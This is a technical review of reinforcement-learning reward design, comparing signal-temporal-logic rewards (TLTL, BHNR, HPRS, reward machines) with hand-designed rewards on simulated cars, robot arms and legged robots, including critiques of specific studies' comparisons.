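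A wall is solid and the episode ends on contact, so the margin for "never touch the walls" stops at about 0 when the car crashes. The lap margin is far below that for most of the lap. Robustness takes the smaller of the two margins, so a car that hits a wall after covering 60% of the track scores −0.4, and the crash doesn't affect its score. Robustness ranks this car above a careful one that has covered 30% when time runs out, which scores −0.7.

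Li and colleagues' robot arm could pass through obstacles, so a collision could produce the worst margin. If the re-test's formula includes comfort as an "always" requirement, a crash would also show up in the centreline margin, because a car at the wall is about as far from the centre as it can be.

Discounting has the opposite effect and favors caution. If the racing car crashes at step 80, its −0.4 is discounted to −0.18, while the careful car's −0.7 is discounted to −0.03. The published details aren't enough to tell which effect should be stronger on a given task. In the car-following task, the TLTL policies were almost all safe but finished in only 12% of episodes, so the effect favoring caution was stronger there.

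BHNR failed mostly on safety. None of its policies completed a safe episode in solo driving, on the cart-pole or as a humanoid. The policies may have learned nothing useful, since an untrained humanoid also falls over. Berducci and colleagues describe unsafe policies as pursuing the target too aggressively, but that isn't needed to explain these results.

This is plausible given how the windowed reward works. Berducci and colleagues used BHNR with the filtering scheme of Rodionova and colleagues, which multiplies scores of 0 or 1. Completing the lap falls inside the window only in the lap's last steps, so the product of the scores is 0 at every earlier step, and a car about to crash gets the same reward as one driving well. In Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's cart-pole task, the pole starts nearly upright and the cart near the centre, so the agent can earn a reward from the start.

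If the code kept signed margins instead, the incentive would be worse. Suppose the lap is always the requirement with the lowest margin, so each step's reward is minus the fraction of the lap still to go. Ignoring the window's short look-ahead, a perfect lap in 200 steps has a discounted return of about −57. A car that drives at the same speed but crashes at step 20 gets about −17, so the agent would maximize its return by hitting a wall as soon as possible.

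### Other causes besides masking

Berducci and colleagues conclude that logical rewards such as TLTL and BHNR are weak when there are many requirements, because a dominant requirement can mask the others even after normalisation. The results support this only in part. The TLTL reward never reached the target on the two tasks with five requirements, and all its partial successes came on tasks with six or seven. Because the tasks also differ in difficulty, the comparison neither shows nor rules out an effect of the number of requirements.

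The two weighted sums from the driving comparison provide a better test. They add up the requirements, so there is no minimum to mask anything, and they arrive at every step. They still produced over-cautious policies:

| Task | Sum, equal weights | Sum, decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
| Lunar lander | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Walker, flat | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
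| Walker, hardcore | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Ant | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 |

The humanoid stayed upright in about nine episodes out of ten but never reached its destination. If the sums include each requirement's score at every step, as the description suggests, a robot that stands still receives the safety score for the whole episode, and walking puts that score at risk. Masking and late reward can therefore each make a robot over-cautious, but a reward with neither can do so too. HPRS rewards changes in its potential, so a robot that stands still receives almost nothing.

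But on the cart-pole and the lander, which are simple machines with short lists of requirements, the equal-weight sum was as good as HPRS, and both were better than the expert reward.

### Expert rewards on the lander and the walking robots

The expert rewards also varied in quality across tasks. On the hardcore walker, policies trained with the expert reward were safe in 84% of episodes but finished in only 29%, compared with 85% for HPRS. Speed is a likely reason, since episodes last at most 500 steps and the HPRS specification encourages a minimum forward speed. However, we can't tell from the success rates whether the walkers trained with the expert reward were too slow or got stuck at an obstacle.

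On the lander, the expert reward was slightly safer than HPRS (0.98 against 0.91) but reached the target less often (0.72 against 0.91). On the flat walker and the ant, the expert reward scored a few points higher than HPRS on both safety and reaching the target.

The humanoid is the clearest case against HPRS. Both rewards kept it upright in 99% of episodes, but it reached the goal in 99% with the expert reward and in 74% with HPRS. Berducci and colleagues claim that HPRS comes within 5% of the best reward on all tasks. That holds for the completion rate weighted by comfort, where HPRS scores 0.28 on the humanoid and the expert reward 0.23, but not for completion itself. The expert reward also scores higher on the humanoid by their own measure, with about 1.54 against at most 1.5 for HPRS.

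The comfort requirements made a large difference to how the legged robots moved. Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with and without them, as they did for the cars:

| Robot | Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, flat | Body close to level | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Walker, hardcore | Body close to level | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Ant | Small actions | 0.59 | 0.02 |
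| Ant | Joints within limits | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Ant | Minimum forward speed | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | Small actions | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Upright posture | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Humanoid | Minimum forward speed | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without comfort requirements, the ant spent nearly all its time with its joints outside their limits. A designer would reject such a gait on a physical robot, but it violates neither the safety nor the target requirement. The lander behaved the same with and without comfort requirements because it met them almost all the time anyway.

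The forward speed result suggests a badly chosen threshold. The HPRS ant reached its goal in 90% of episodes while almost never moving at the required speed. HPRS still gives partial reward for getting closer to the threshold, but a designer who wanted that speed would have to notice the failure after training, adjust the specification and train again, just as when tuning a weight.

### The quality of the re-test

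The 2025 journal version reports the same success rates, to two decimals, for all five tasks in the 2022 preprint. It therefore adds three new tasks to the earlier experiment without repeating it.

One concern is that the inventors of HPRS implemented the competing methods themselves. They say they re-implemented the baselines to work with current software, and that the lack of a common framework makes the originals hard to reproduce fully. They published their code and training logs, so other researchers can check the details. A basic error in the robustness calculation is unlikely, because two of them, Dejan Ničković and Radu Grosu, helped invent the filtering scheme that BHNR uses, and Ničković co-wrote RTAMT, the program that computed the robustness for TLTL.

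The rival rewards may not have been tuned as carefully as their supporters would have tuned them. BHNR needs a window length, and neither version of the paper gives one or mentions trying several. The TLTL formula seems to be a mechanical translation of the requirement list. Someone writing a TLTL specification by hand would probably have left out smoothness or set a loose limit on it, because joining the requirements with "and" makes a jerky command count as much as a collision.

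The cart-pole raises the same question. Berducci and colleagues write that the cart must give up balancing the pole to pass under the obstacle. If so, no policy could satisfy a formula that required the pole to stay balanced at all times. In their comfort measurements, however, the pole stayed within the balance limit practically all the time under HPRS, so the limit was probably loose enough for the cart to pass under the obstacle without exceeding it.

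The learning algorithm's settings favoured the expert reward, as in the driving tasks. For the tasks that used PPO instead of SAC, Berducci and colleagues used settings that the developers of Orbit, a robot simulation framework, had already tuned. HPRS had the same disadvantage as the earlier logical rewards, which makes its results more impressive. But the disadvantage is probably greater for a reward that comes once per episode than for one that comes at every step, like the expert reward.

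The largest change from the original TLTL study is the learning algorithm. Unlike REPS, SAC learns the value of individual actions with neural networks, and must determine from a single reward at the end of an episode which of several hundred actions mattered. On the hardcore walker, three million steps contain about 6,000 full-length episodes, so a policy that always lasted to the time limit would have received about that many informative rewards. The arm that visited three goals in order had 10,000 or 15,000 episodes and a far smaller policy to learn.

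The re-test therefore shows that the two rewards don't carry over to harder tasks when used with a standard deep learning algorithm, which is how most people would use them today. It doesn't show that the original results were wrong, since the arm did learn to place toast. Better settings might turn 0.45 into 0.8, but they probably wouldn't turn five zeros out of eight into a draw with the expert reward.

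### What a replication would need

An independent team would first have to use its own code to reproduce the original successes, such as Li and colleagues' simulated arm and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's cart-pole. Otherwise, a second failure on the harder tasks could again be due to a faulty implementation.

The team could then change one thing at a time. Running the same arm task with REPS and with SAC would measure the effect of the learner. Running it with obstacles that the arm can pass through, and again with collisions that end the episode, would test the explanation for the hidden crashes. To test masking directly, the team could keep the robot and goal fixed and add requirements one by one, from two to seven. If masking is the main cause, performance with the TLTL reward should get steadily worse, while performance with a weighted sum should decline less.

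Each reward would also need the same tuning budget, including the window length for BHNR and the weights for the hand-designed reward. The results should list success and violation counts for each seed, because an average success rate of 0.45 could come from five policies that succeed 90% of the time and five that never succeed.

No independent replication seems to exist, although a thesis or workshop paper could contain one. A 2022 paper by Berducci and Grosu re-tested the TLTL reward, but both of them helped invent HPRS.

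The closest independent evidence is the 2026 experiment by Bozkurt and colleagues. They knew of no method that could handle arbitrarily nested STL formulas, so they built generic baselines that learned from robustness at every step instead of running TLTL or BHNR as published. They trained with PPO at its default settings for 400,000 steps, with five seeds.

Even on Bozkurt and colleagues' easier specification, which had no time limits, agents trained on robustness succeeded less often than agents trained on an automaton-based reward in four of the five environments. They did about as well only in Fetch, a robot arm task. The formula was about as short as those of Li and colleagues, so robustness can be a poor training signal for a neural network even when there are few requirements to mask. Bozkurt and colleagues didn't train with an expert reward, so it is unknown whether one would have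 done better on these tasks.

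## Simulated road driving: cruise control, highway traffic and traffic rules

A car has to make progress, avoid other road users, obey traffic law and keep its passengers comfortable. A designer who writes its reward by hand has to weight each of these goals. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys studies in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The usual reward terms it lists include penalties for entering the oncoming lane and for jerky steering, rewards for a safe time gap behind the car ahead, and a small bonus for every step without a collision.

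### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether hand-designed rewards describe good driving. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers to fill gaps in the published descriptions. They also devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

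| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of the 19 publications clearly use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preferences | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | the other 2 accept a crash about every 1 km and every 0.1 km |
| Loopholes | none that ruined the driving, but one racing reward held the car to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | no count; an example is a reward for progress that ignores passenger comfort |
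| Outcomes counted twice | no count; an example is a collision penalty plus a penalty for repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | all 8 teams that described their design process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of the 10 closely studied publications |

The preference check, which needs only arithmetic, compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the second, so a sound reward should score that trip higher.

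They applied the check to the reward that CARLA's developers published with the simulator:

reward per step = (metres gained along the route) + 0.05 × (gain in speed, km/h) − 0.00002 × (collision damage) − 2 × (gain in overlap with the pavement) − 2 × (gain in overlap with the other lane)

Collision damage is measured from 0 to 1. A car that swerves into the other lane and wrecks itself halfway along a 1 km route at 60 km/h earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for entering the other lane and 0.00002 for the damage, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. Its total is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for a car that arrives safely.

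A crash still lowers the agent's return under this reward, because the episode ends and the car earns no points for the second half of the route. Discounting removes most of that loss. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their totals, but CARLA's lead developer told them that the discount factor was probably 0.99. With that factor, at ten steps a second and counting only distance, the discounted return is about 158 for the trip that ends in a crash and about 166 for the complete trip, a difference of under 5%.

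The two rewards that rank the parked car higher still favour very risky driving. For each, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. The reward from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, gives about −31 for a successful 40 m trip, −120 for waiting until time runs out, and −2,342 for a crash halfway. Driving scores higher than staying parked if the car completes more than 25 trips per crash, which is roughly one crash per kilometre. (The appendix prints −516 for the crash, omitting the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but the final figure matches the full penalty.) By their rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

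To make the CARLA reward as cautious as a drunk teenage driver, the designer would need a collision penalty of about two million, on a scale where a metre of progress earns one point. Such a penalty could stop an agent from learning to drive, since nearly all its early attempts end in crashes and staying parked carries no penalty. Knox and colleagues expect this objection and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training.

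Logical rewards can fail the preference check. In the first section's example, robustness was also higher for the path that clips the obstacle than for staying put. HPRS passes, at least without discounting.

All eight teams tuned their reward weights by trial and error until their learning algorithm drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only that algorithm and that length of training, so a study that reuses it with a different algorithm can make hand-designed rewards look worse than they are.

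The audit in *Reward (Mis)design* covers rewards published up to about 2020 and doesn't measure how the trained cars drove. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but called the audit's eight checks impractical to carry out by hand in complex traffic.

Designers also still find faults in their rewards after training. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that sums terms for car following, traffic rules, speed and collisions. Its designers first tried to teach traffic rules with a reward that changed in steps with distance. The cars didn't comply consistently, so the designers added a virtual vehicle ahead of the car to make it stop more reliably.

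### Cruise control with a learned model

Two of the first researchers to apply STL to road driving were the inventors of BHNR. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, with Parv Kapoor as first author, included adaptive cruise control in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They used robustness to plan actions, without training a policy on it:

1. The car drives at random in the simulator, and a neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
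2. At every step, an optimiser proposes short sequences of actions, and the network predicts where each one leads.
3. The optimiser looks for the sequence with the highest robustness. The car carries out its first action and then plans again.

This method avoids the credit-assignment problem, because the planner scores whole predicted trajectories. The network also doesn't depend on the task, so a designer can change the formula without collecting new data.

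In the cruise-control task, the car ahead accelerates and brakes erratically in an attempt to cause a crash. The specification is

eventually always (15 < gap < 50)

As in Li and colleagues' first arm task, "eventually always" depends only on the last step. The planner looks two steps ahead, so it scores each sequence by the gap at the end of those two steps. The score is the smaller of (gap − 15) and (50 − gap), which equals

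17.5 − |gap − 32.5|

The logical objective is therefore an ordinary distance penalty with a target gap of 32.5, which a person could have written by hand in one line. The formula's contribution was to let the designer state a permitted range instead of a target.

The formula also doesn't rule out collisions. A car that hits the one ahead and later drops back to a gap of 30 satisfies it, provided the simulation continues after the impact. Adding "and always (gap > 0)" would exclude such cases.

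| Task | Random training trajectories | Robustness, 30 runs | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 400 | 7.68 ± 5.47 | 17.5 |
| Parking | 400 | 0.0169 ± 0.0038 | 0.02 |
| Arm reaches a point | 2,000 | 0.067 ± 0.006 | 0.1 |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the cruise-control robustness as consistently positive, but if 5.47 is the standard deviation and the results are roughly normally distributed, about one run in twelve would end outside the permitted range. They don't report how often the cars collided.

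The parking formula requires the car to come within 0.02 of the parking spot's centre in both directions at some moment. It doesn't constrain speed or heading, although the planner has access to both. A car that crossed the spot sideways without stopping would meet the specification, so a score near the maximum of 0.02 shows accurate steering but not that the car parked.

The abstract describes a pick-and-place robot, but the experiment only moves a simulated Fetch arm's hand to a point in space. The formula is "eventually within 0.1 of the goal along each axis". The hand succeeded every time, and at its closest it was typically about 0.033 from the goal on the worst axis. Li and colleagues' toast task was harder because the robot also had to time the release of its gripper.

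Kapoor and colleagues didn't use a hand-designed reward to guide any controller, in driving or on the arm. They did score their formula-guided controllers by the standard rewards of two other simulated tasks. In cart-pole, the controller consistently collected the maximum of 200. In the other task, a car has to rock itself out of a valley, and an average reward of 90 counts as a solution. They write that their controller achieved this, but their table gives 89.06 ± 4.57, just below the threshold. These results show that a planner guided by a formula can do well on a hand-designed reward. Testing whether the formula was the better objective would have required running the same planner with the hand-designed reward.

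### Highway traffic with hand-set payments

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas to detect events and leaves the size of each reward to the designer. A reward machine is a set of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Here, the STL formulas decide when the machine moves. The agent knows which stage it is in, which gives it memory that an ordinary reward lacks.

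The highway simulator, highway-env, contains a multi-lane road with other vehicles. The agent can turn left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The simulator's original reward has a speed term and a collision term. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also wanted the car to prefer the right lane, and wrote formulas for three kinds of unwanted behaviour:

- a car has been too close in front for ten steps;
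- the agent has driven at a speed of 25 or less for ten steps;
- the agent has stayed out of the right lane for ten steps.

The time limits are useful here because being close to another vehicle for a moment is normal during a lane change, but staying close for ten steps is tailgating. A reward that depends only on the current state can't distinguish the two.

As printed, though, the formula for "too close" sets an upper limit on the other car's sideways position but no lower limit. If positions are relative to the agent, a nearby vehicle several lanes to the left has a negative sideways position, so it also counts as a danger. A designer could easily miss this error, because the formula looks right when the other car is in the same lane.

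Training lasted 500,000 steps, with 100 test episodes after every 100,000 steps. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained agents with several settings of the rewards and penalties, and all the agents improved. Lowering the value for staying out of the right lane made the agents use that lane more. The researchers present this as an advantage because the designer can choose which goal takes priority. Adjusting these values is also weight tuning, although the weights apply to events that are easier to interpret than a sum of distances.

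The highway experiment didn't include a car trained with the simulator's original reward, so it doesn't compare logical and hand-designed rewards. Its results appear only as curves, and the number of seeds isn't given.

The test is also lenient. The long formula for right-lane driving requires only 15 consecutive steps in that lane somewhere in the first 100, so a car that spends the other 85 in the left lane still passes.

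The same paper does compare two rewards on a simpler task, in which an agent on a grid has to pick up a key and then open a door. The original reward comes only when the door opens, while the reward machine also gives a reward for picking up the key. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained each version five times on each of seven grid sizes. All 35 agents with the reward machine learned the task. Based on the averages in their table, 21 of the 35 agents with the original reward learned it, including only one of five on the largest grid.

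This is a clear advantage over a sparse reward, but a person could add a bonus for the key without temporal logic. The comparison lacks a hand-designed reward with sensible intermediate steps, as did the test of Li and colleagues' stepwise reward on the arm.

Their cart-pole experiment shows that a reward machine can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. The agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the ten trained agents stopped at A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode, since moving on risked dropping the pole. The designers then added a formula that ends the episode when the cart has been stuck on the left side for 300 steps. After that, all ten agents reached B. The designers had to notice the problem in the trained agents and patch the reward, as they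 would with a hand-designed one.

### Several cars and one open lane

Traffic jams add a further difficulty, because each car's best action depends on what the others do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set up a scene in CARLA in which broken-down vehicles block three lanes. Three autonomous cars have to get through the one lane that remains. Each has four requirements:

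- always keep a safe distance from the other cars;
- eventually reach the destination;
- if near the narrow passage, come to a stop within a set time;
- if near the narrow passage, wait there for less than a maximum time.

The last two are conditional rules, which temporal logic expresses easily. "If P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q", and its robustness is the larger of the margins for "not P" and "Q". A car far from the passage satisfies both rules without doing anything.

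The safe distance grows with the square of the difference in speed between two cars, divided by twice the acceleration limit. Because squaring removes the sign, the formula is correct when a car is closing in on its leader but needlessly strict when the leader is pulling away. At a limit of 5 metres per second squared, a speed difference of 5 metres per second adds 2.5 m in both cases.

The method section defines the reward as the robustness of each car's combined specification, but the experiments use a weighted sum of the separate robustness values plus a constant. The sum removes masking but needs weights again, and these must also convert metres and waiting times to a common scale. The sum also lets a car make up for following too closely by getting nearer to its destination.

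Wang and colleagues compared their STL-guided cars with cars trained on a hand-designed reward, which was based on widely used rewards from earlier studies. They report that the cars trained on the hand-designed reward failed to get through the open lane in time and collided with one another, while the STL-guided cars had higher returns and a higher safety rate. Two features of the comparison favour the logical reward.

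The first is that they computed every car's return with the STL reward, which favours the cars trained on it, much as robustness did in Li and colleagues' comparison.

The STL-guided car also has a safety shield, which checks each action against a model of the car's motion and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. A shield like this prevents collisions whatever reward the car learned from. Wang and colleagues describe comparing the whole STL-guided algorithm, including the shield, with a learner that uses the original task reward. If the rival cars had no shield, the difference in safety can't be credited to the reward. A fair test would give both groups a shield, or neither, and count collisions and completed trips.

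### Rules that override other rules

Traffic rules conflict more often than a robot arm's requirements do. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. A yes-or-no rule treats this simply as a violation, so the paper recommends STL, whose robustness measure penalizes a small excess less than a large one.

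Degree alone doesn't settle which rule should give way, however. German traffic law generally forbids crossing a solid line, but it makes an exception when something blocks the lane. Suppose an obstacle stands 10 m ahead of a car and its goal is 20 m ahead. The specification says never hit the obstacle, never cross the line and eventually reach the goal. No trajectory satisfies all three, so robustness has to choose between violations:

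| Action | Largest violation | Robustness in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the obstacle, 1.5 m over the line | line | −1.5 |
| Drive into the obstacle | 10 m short of the goal | −10 |
| Wait | 20 m short of the goal | −20 |

Crossing the line scores highest only because the designer measures the car's position relative to the line in metres. In centimetres, crossing would score −150, and driving into the obstacle would score highest. Even in metres, driving into the obstacle scores higher than waiting.

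A ranked specification orders outcomes sensibly whatever units are used. If avoiding collisions ranks above reaching the goal, and reaching the goal above staying behind the line, then crossing is best, waiting is next and the collision is worst. On a clear road the car can satisfy all three, so it should still stay behind the line. HPRS could express this ranking by treating the line rule as a comfort requirement.

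A ranking can still permit more than the law does. For example, a car stuck behind a slow lorry might miss its time limit unless it crosses the line, so the ranking would allow it to cross. The legal exception for a blocked lane doesn't clearly cover that case.

A strict ranking also handles uncertainty poorly. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that always puts a lower collision risk first would stay parked. Practical methods therefore turn the ranking back into numbers, so that the car can accept a small risk to make progress.

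In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test a method based on a "rulebook", a list of rules ranked by priority. The rulebook idea comes from earlier theoretical work by Censi and colleagues. Their version has three rules written in linear temporal logic, whose formulas are either true or false. "Always avoid collisions" ranks above "always stay in lane" and "always stay on the road", which rank equally.

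At each decision, the agent chooses a short trajectory and receives a penalty if any point on it breaks a rule. For the two lower rules, the penalty is proportional to the length of the trajectory. Near an obstacle, the system multiplies these penalties by 0.1.

Suppose that passing an obstacle takes 20 m in the oncoming lane and that the lane penalty is 4 points per metre, a value chosen here for illustration. Reaching the goal earns 60 points. With the full lane penalty, passing loses 80 points, for a total of −20. A car that stops behind the obstacle gets 0, because even the penalty for driving too slowly is proportional to the distance covered. Waiting is therefore better. With the rulebook active, passing loses 8 points and the total is 52.

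The factor of 0.1 is a weight that depends on the situation, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve the ranking. A long enough stretch in the wrong lane can still add up to a larger penalty than a collision, depending on the collision penalty. The penalty for leaving the road also falls to a tenth near an obstacle, so the reward treats driving on the pavement like crossing the line. Preventing this would require putting the two rules on separate levels.

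Bogdoll and colleagues made 1,000 scenarios, each with an 80 m route and an object somewhere in the lane, and used 800 for training. Each agent trained for 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 in ordinary traffic. The agents learned from bird's-eye images. Most of the results are for one learning algorithm, DreamerV3, which learns a model of the agent's surroundings.

The baseline was the same reward with all priority factors fixed at 1. Because the rules and penalties were identical, the experiment isolates the effect of relaxing the lower-priority rules near an obstacle. Bogdoll and colleagues did not test an independently hand-designed reward, and both versions involved manual tuning because their shared components came from a small set of experiments.

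They measured how far each car got and whether it finished in the right lane. Both measures are separate from the training rewards:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct control of steering and acceleration | too hard for the agents |
| Direct control, with rulebook | no clear change |
| Agent chooses trajectories | much better on both measures |
| Agent chooses trajectories, with rulebook | better again, but short of full success |

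Most of the improvement came from letting the agent choose trajectories. In those versions the speed is constant, so the agent decides only how far to move sideways and apparently can't choose to wait. Its main alternative to crossing the line is to hit the obstacle, so even the unrelaxed reward may favour crossing. This could explain why the rulebook added only a modest further gain.

Bogdoll and colleagues report learning curves, but not collision rates, rates of rule violation or the number of seeds. In most of the failures, the car returned to its own lane too early. The lane penalty returns to full size once the car leaves the area where the rulebook is active, which gives the agent an incentive to return quickly, but they don't test whether this was the cause.

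The system also gets its information about obstacles directly from the simulator. A real car would have to recognise when an exception applies. If it wrongly concluded that one did, the penalty for crossing a solid line into traffic would be ten times smaller.

Another way to combine traffic rules is to average them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and text instructions into driving commands. The system tries several actions in the same scene and scores each by the average over the rules that apply there, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied and minus a penalty for departing from what a human expert did.

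Averaging over only the applicable rules gives each of them the same weight. If a rule scores 1 when the car satisfies it and 0 when the car breaks it, running a red light lowers the average by 0.5 when two rules apply and by 0.1 when ten do. The same offence therefore lowers the reward less in a more complicated scene, where it is probably more dangerous. The reward also doesn't include completing the trip, so the penalty for departing from the expert's actions has to keep the car from standing still.

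## Four-legged walking: specified gaits against hand-crafted and machine-written rewards

A gait is the order and timing in which an animal or a legged robot puts its feet down. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a bound, the two front legs land together, followed by the two hind legs. A snapshot with all four feet on the ground could belong to either, so recognising a gait requires observing movement over time, which temporal logic can describe. Berducci and colleagues trained a simulated ant and humanoid only to reach a goal, without specifying a gait.

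*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, July 2026) describes three gaits as STL formulas. Its authors, who include BHNR co-inventor Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, trained Google's four-legged robot Barkour in MuJoCo XLA, a physics simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, by DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, had already described gaits with reward machines, whose rules refer to foot contacts. A contact is either on or off, whereas Atasever and colleagues use robustness, so a nearly correct gait can earn more than a badly wrong one.

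### Three gaits as formulas

Animals change gait as they speed up, and biologists predict the change with the Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravity and h is leg length. Atasever and colleagues took transition values of 0.15 and 0.74 from earlier work, which correspond to about 0.78 and 1.73 metres per second for Barkour's 0.41 m legs. They set the gait boundaries at 0.7 and 1.7 metres per second. The robot's commanded speed determines which gait's formula applies.

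Each formula has three groups of requirements. The safety group limits the torque in each joint to 18 newton-metres, the most the motors can deliver, and also limits the body's tilt and sets a minimum height. The tracking group keeps the forward, sideways and turning speeds close to the command. The gait group is about the feet:

| Gait | Requirements on the feet |
|---|---|
| Walking trot (up to 0.7 m/s) | diagonal legs move nearly in time; at least 92% of two-foot contacts are diagonal; three or more feet are down at least once every 0.22 s |
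| Trot (0.7 to 1.7 m/s) | diagonal legs move nearly in time; at least 99% of two-foot contacts are diagonal; exactly two feet are down at least 70% of the time |
| Bound (above 1.7 m/s) | no feet are down at least 4% of the time, only front feet 18%, only hind feet 16%, and all four 10% to 30%; at most 3% of two-foot contacts are diagonal; each pair lands at least once |

The percentages cover a short window of recent time steps, which turns on-off contacts into numbers with a margin. If a trotting robot had exactly two feet down in 18 of the last 24 steps, its share is 0.75 and its margin is 0.05. Some of these requirements are weak. A bounding robot needs to be off the ground for only 4% of the window, which at 50 steps a second is one step, or a fiftieth of a second in every half second.

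Atasever and colleagues set the thresholds by fitting the formulas to 50 recorded runs from each of three expert policies, specialised in low, middle and high speeds. To get the experts, they adapted an existing model, revised its reward and trained it in stages. The logical reward therefore depended on a hand-designed one, and its formulas partly describe the behaviour that the hand-designed reward produced.

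### From margins to a reward at every step

BHNR's window looks ahead from each step. The window here looks back over the last 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, which is about one cycle of slow walking. At every step, the agent receives

reward = w₁ tanh(safety) + w₂ tanh(tracking) + w₃ tanh(gait) − 0.000001 × effort

Effort is the sum of the squared joint torques, averaged over the window. The tanh function keeps each group's value between −1 and 1. The weights lie between 1.0 and 1.3.

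A soft minimum combines the margins within each group. It is a weighted average in which a margin z has a weight proportional to e^(−βz), so the smallest margins count most. It approaches the ordinary minimum as β grows and equals the plain average at β = 0. The first version of the paper lists β = 0.5 for walking and trotting and 0.1 for bounding. For margins well below 1, both values give nearly a plain average.

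This choice matters a great deal for speed tracking. When the robot walks, the tolerance is 0.55 m/s for forward speed but only 0.05 for sideways speed and turning. If the command is 0.3 m/s straight ahead, a robot that stands still has margins of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, while a robot that follows the command exactly has margins of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Way of combining the margins | Stands still | Walks at 0.3 m/s |
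|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The robot that stands still satisfies every tracking requirement. With an ordinary minimum, its forward speed would not affect the reward, because the sideways and turning margins would be smaller, and it would earn as much for tracking as the perfect walker. The soft minimum gives the walker about 0.08 more per step, out of a possible total of about 3.1. The agent learns to match the commanded speed because the reward rises as it gets closer to that speed, not because of the threshold in the formula.

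However, the soft minimum no longer shows whether the robot satisfied the group. With margins of 0.45, −0.15 and 0.05, it is 0.09, which is positive even though the robot is drifting sideways by more than the formula allows. The first version of the paper calls this soft minimum "sign-preserving", but the printed equation doesn't preserve the sign.

The safety value can also reward the wrong behaviour when its margins have different units. Suppose the tilt margins are 0.1 radians, the height margin is 0.05 m, and the code measures torque in newton-metres. If the robot's hardest-working joint uses 16 newton-metres, the torque margin is 2 and the safety value is 0.30. If that joint uses only 8, the margin is 10 and the value falls to 0.11, because a large margin gets almost no weight in the average. The robot that uses less torque therefore earns less reward. The effort penalty is far too small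 to correct this, since even 16 newton-metres in all 12 joints subtracts only 0.003 per step. The appendix lists scales for tanh that the printed equation omits, so the code may behave differently.

The policy observes the last 15 steps, but the reward covers 30, so part of the reward depends on steps the agent can no longer see. This is a milder form of the memory problem described in the first section.

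### The comparison with other rewards

Atasever and colleagues compared their reward with three alternatives. The first was a hand-crafted weighted sum, which the first version of the paper takes from *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for training robots in simulation. The second was an oracle that picks the expert policy trained for each commanded speed, so it is a reference point and not a single learned controller. The third was Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code from a description of the task.

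Training used PPO. The revised paper reports 400 million steps, about three months of robot time, while the first version lists 200 million. The tests covered nine forward speeds, with 20 ten-second runs at each. A run succeeds if its average forward speed after the first second is within 15% of the commanded speed. Energy use is measured as cost of transport, the energy spent divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled, so lower is better.

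Neither this paper nor its follow-up states how many training seeds the researchers used. At most speeds, the 20 runs all succeeded or all failed, so they provide little information beyond how that one trained policy performed.

The figures for all four are in the follow-up of September 2026, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*. Each cell gives the success rate and then the cost of transport:

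| Command (m/s) | Hand-crafted | Oracle | Text2Reward | Human-written STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% / 1.20 | 100% / 0.92 | 100% / 1.10 | 100% / 2.10 |
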